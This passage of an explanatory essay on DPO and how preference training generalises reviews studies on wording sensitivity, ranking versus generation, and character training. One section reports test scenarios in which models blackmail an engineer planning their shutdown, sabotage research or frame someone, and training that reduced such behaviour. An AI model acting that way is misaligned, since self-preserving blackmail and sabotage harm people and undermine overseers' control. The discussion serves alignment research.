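DPO's implicit reward is a log-probability, so it depends on the particular tokens in a response. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so if the chosen response starts with "Certainly", making that word more likely can make "Sure" less likely, although a judge would accept either. Under the same assumption of fixed hidden states, Razin and colleagues prove that training on single-token responses never changes the difference in reward between two tokens absent from the data, so accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%. This matches the zero in Im and Li's formula.

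In a test with real models, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained four small models to prefer the first group. Ordinary reward models and DPO's implicit reward both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models were still perfect, but DPO's implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. The DPO models had learned to favour the wording of the chosen responses rather than agreement.

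A model trained on only eight fixed responses can unusually easily learn to rely on their wording. Ren and Sutherland used thousands of varied pairs, and found that rephrasings of rejected responses lost probability faster than rephrasings of chosen ones, as they should. Both experiments trained models on chosen as well as rejected responses, so this kind of fragile learning isn't unique to negative examples.

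Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison with UltraFeedback and six models of up to 8 billion parameters. The ordinary reward models performed better when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. But when the test switched from general chat to mathematics and code, DPO's implicit reward did about as well or better. The same pattern appeared when they trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code.

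This seems to conflict with the 90% win rate in the study by Lin and colleagues, but their unfamiliar datasets were mostly chat, instructions and summaries. These may differ from the training data more in wording than in subject, and DPO's implicit reward is weakest when the wording changes. On this evidence, what DPO teaches carries over at least partly to new subjects, but it is more sensitive to wording than one would expect of a preference about content.

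### Judging well without being able to answer

A model can learn to rank answers well and still fail to produce correct ones. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. They trained Pythia-1B with the DPO loss on pairs of routes, one correct and one incorrect. On new networks, the model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. But when asked to produce a route, the DPO-trained model never found a correct one, even for networks in the training set.

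This is possible because, by their theorem, a model can give every correct response an implicit reward at least $\delta$ higher than that of every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 148. If the reference model produced a correct route once in a trillion attempts, the trained model could rank every pair correctly and still need billions of attempts to produce one.

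This is close to what critics mean when they say that DPO doesn't teach a model what to do. It happened because of the model's starting point, even though every training pair contained a correct answer. Ranking tests on new prompts can therefore show that a preference carries over, but not that the model will generate the responses it ranks higher.

### Unfamiliar problems in mathematics

The cleanest way to test this worry would be to train one model only on rejected responses and another on full preference pairs, then compare their responses to unfamiliar kinds of prompt. None of the studies of new prompts and new data described here does this.

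The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model only on wrong solutions, it also improved on two competitions outside the training data. But these were still competition problems, and the model already had most of the relevant ability, which corresponds to C starting with a substantial share of the probability in the example above.

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) reports an eight-fold gain in efficiency from using incorrect solutions, which is a reason to keep mistakes in a mathematics dataset. But the result covers only mathematics, so it doesn't show whether a model that has learned from incorrect solutions also becomes more careful in other areas, such as legal advice.

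Unintended effects of training can carry over too. The chat models that began to refuse less often after safety training also refused less often on new unsafe prompts.

### Demonstrations that did not carry over

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of safety training that failed to carry over to new situations. It examines what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment. In these tests, a model works as an agent in a fictional company and can pursue its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down.

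Most of the safety data for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in the unfamiliar agent scenarios the model fell back on its pre-training, which included many stories about dangerous AI, and continued the scenario as if it were the opening of a drama. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in one of the scenarios had a name other than Claude.

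They then changed the prior directly. Before the usual chat training, they trained a base model on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other situations in the tests, yet the model misbehaved less often. A larger dataset of such stories, combined with documents about Claude's constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. As in the three-answer example, the same later training gives better results if the good answer starts out more likely.

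Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on scenarios built to resemble the tests. It would be easy to take this as an experiment in penalising bad behaviour, but they mostly used SFT. They collected transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option and trained the model to imitate them. The misalignment rates are averages over tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

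| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Transcripts that avoid the bad action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More transcripts with better reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

To get better reasoning, the researchers told the model to think carefully about its values while it wrote the transcripts, then deleted those instructions before training. With the instructions, the model explained why the unethical option was wrong, whereas it had often ignored that option without them.

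The plain transcripts were positive examples, and the training contained no rejected responses. But the transcripts had only the absence of the bad behaviour in common, so a model could learn little from them except what to avoid. Whether training teaches avoidance thus depends on what the examples contain, as well as on whether the update makes them more or less likely. A rejected response can also teach a model much about what to do if it differs from the chosen one in an instructive way.

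The advice dataset is the more impressive result because it worked as well as the transcripts with about 1/28 as many tokens, even though it was much less like the tests. In the dataset, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. Much of the effect came from having Claude rewrite each response to follow the constitution more closely; without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

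On Anthropic's automated assessment, which looks for misbehaviour in a wider range of situations than these tests, the model trained on advice also did better than those trained on the test-like scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

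Kutasov and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects. Such training would normally include lowering the probability of bad responses, but they report no separate results for it. They also did not run a version with penalties alone, so their results can't show that negative examples carry over worse than positive ones. The results do show that positive examples can also fail to carry over, and that explaining the reasons for a choice helps.

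More varied training data also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more elaborate instructions to ordinary safety chats, reinforcement learning on them reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. The improvement was small, but it required no new kinds of request.

### Using DPO to give a model a character

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in limited contexts. This is a broad judgement about many training methods, so it is a reason not to assume that good behaviour will carry over to new situations, but it is not evidence against DPO or negative examples in particular.

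Experiments on open models are more encouraging. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used DPO to give three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters one of 11 personas, such as sarcastic, poetic, loving or subtly malicious. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model, instructed to act according to these statements, wrote the chosen responses. The model being trained wrote the rejected responses, answering the same prompts without those instructions.

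The training combined DPO with an SFT term for the chosen responses and a penalty for drifting from the reference model. A round of SFT followed, on about 12,000 texts in which the newly trained model reflected on its character or talked to itself.

To test how deep the change went, Maiya and colleagues took 500 prompts from a dataset they hadn't used in training and added instructions telling the model, for example, to stop role-playing and answer naturally. A classifier then predicted the persona from the response. On average across the three models, the trained personas withstood these instructions better than those created by a system prompt or by adding a vector to the model's hidden states.

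In a harder test, the original model answered the first question in its usual style, and the trained model had to continue after the user wrote "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, for which 1 is perfect and random guessing among 11 personas would give about 0.09:

| Model | After the DPO stage | After the added SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
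| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

After the DPO stage alone, the persona persisted in most cases, even though the earlier conversation encouraged the model to return to its old style. The SFT stage, which used positive examples the model had written itself, brought a further gain. A judge model also found the responses after SFT more coherent than those after DPO alone in between 75% and 88% of comparisons.

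The full training also reduced the influence of each model's starting point. Maiya and colleagues had each model choose between two traits at a time from a list of about 150, and used its choices to rank them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three were trained on the loving persona. A model's prior can determine what it does where training gives little guidance, but a consistent set of examples can override that prior, at least for style and attitude.

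The models also became less likely to choose traits opposite to the desired ones, even though the written statements described only what the persona should be like. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the statements. The rejected responses might also have contributed, since training against them pushed each model away from its usual manner.

Maiya and colleagues did not design their experiment to separate the effects of the chosen and rejected responses, but it offers some evidence. The rejected responses for every persona came from the same untrained model answering in its ordinary style, and many of the prompts were the same across personas. Training against that style can make a model stop sounding like a standard assistant, but it can't make one model poetic and another sarcastic. After the DPO stage, the classifier could usually tell the 11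 personas apart on prompts that weren't used in training, so most of what distinguished them must have come from the chosen responses, either through DPO's positive term or through the SFT term that the researchers had added to it.
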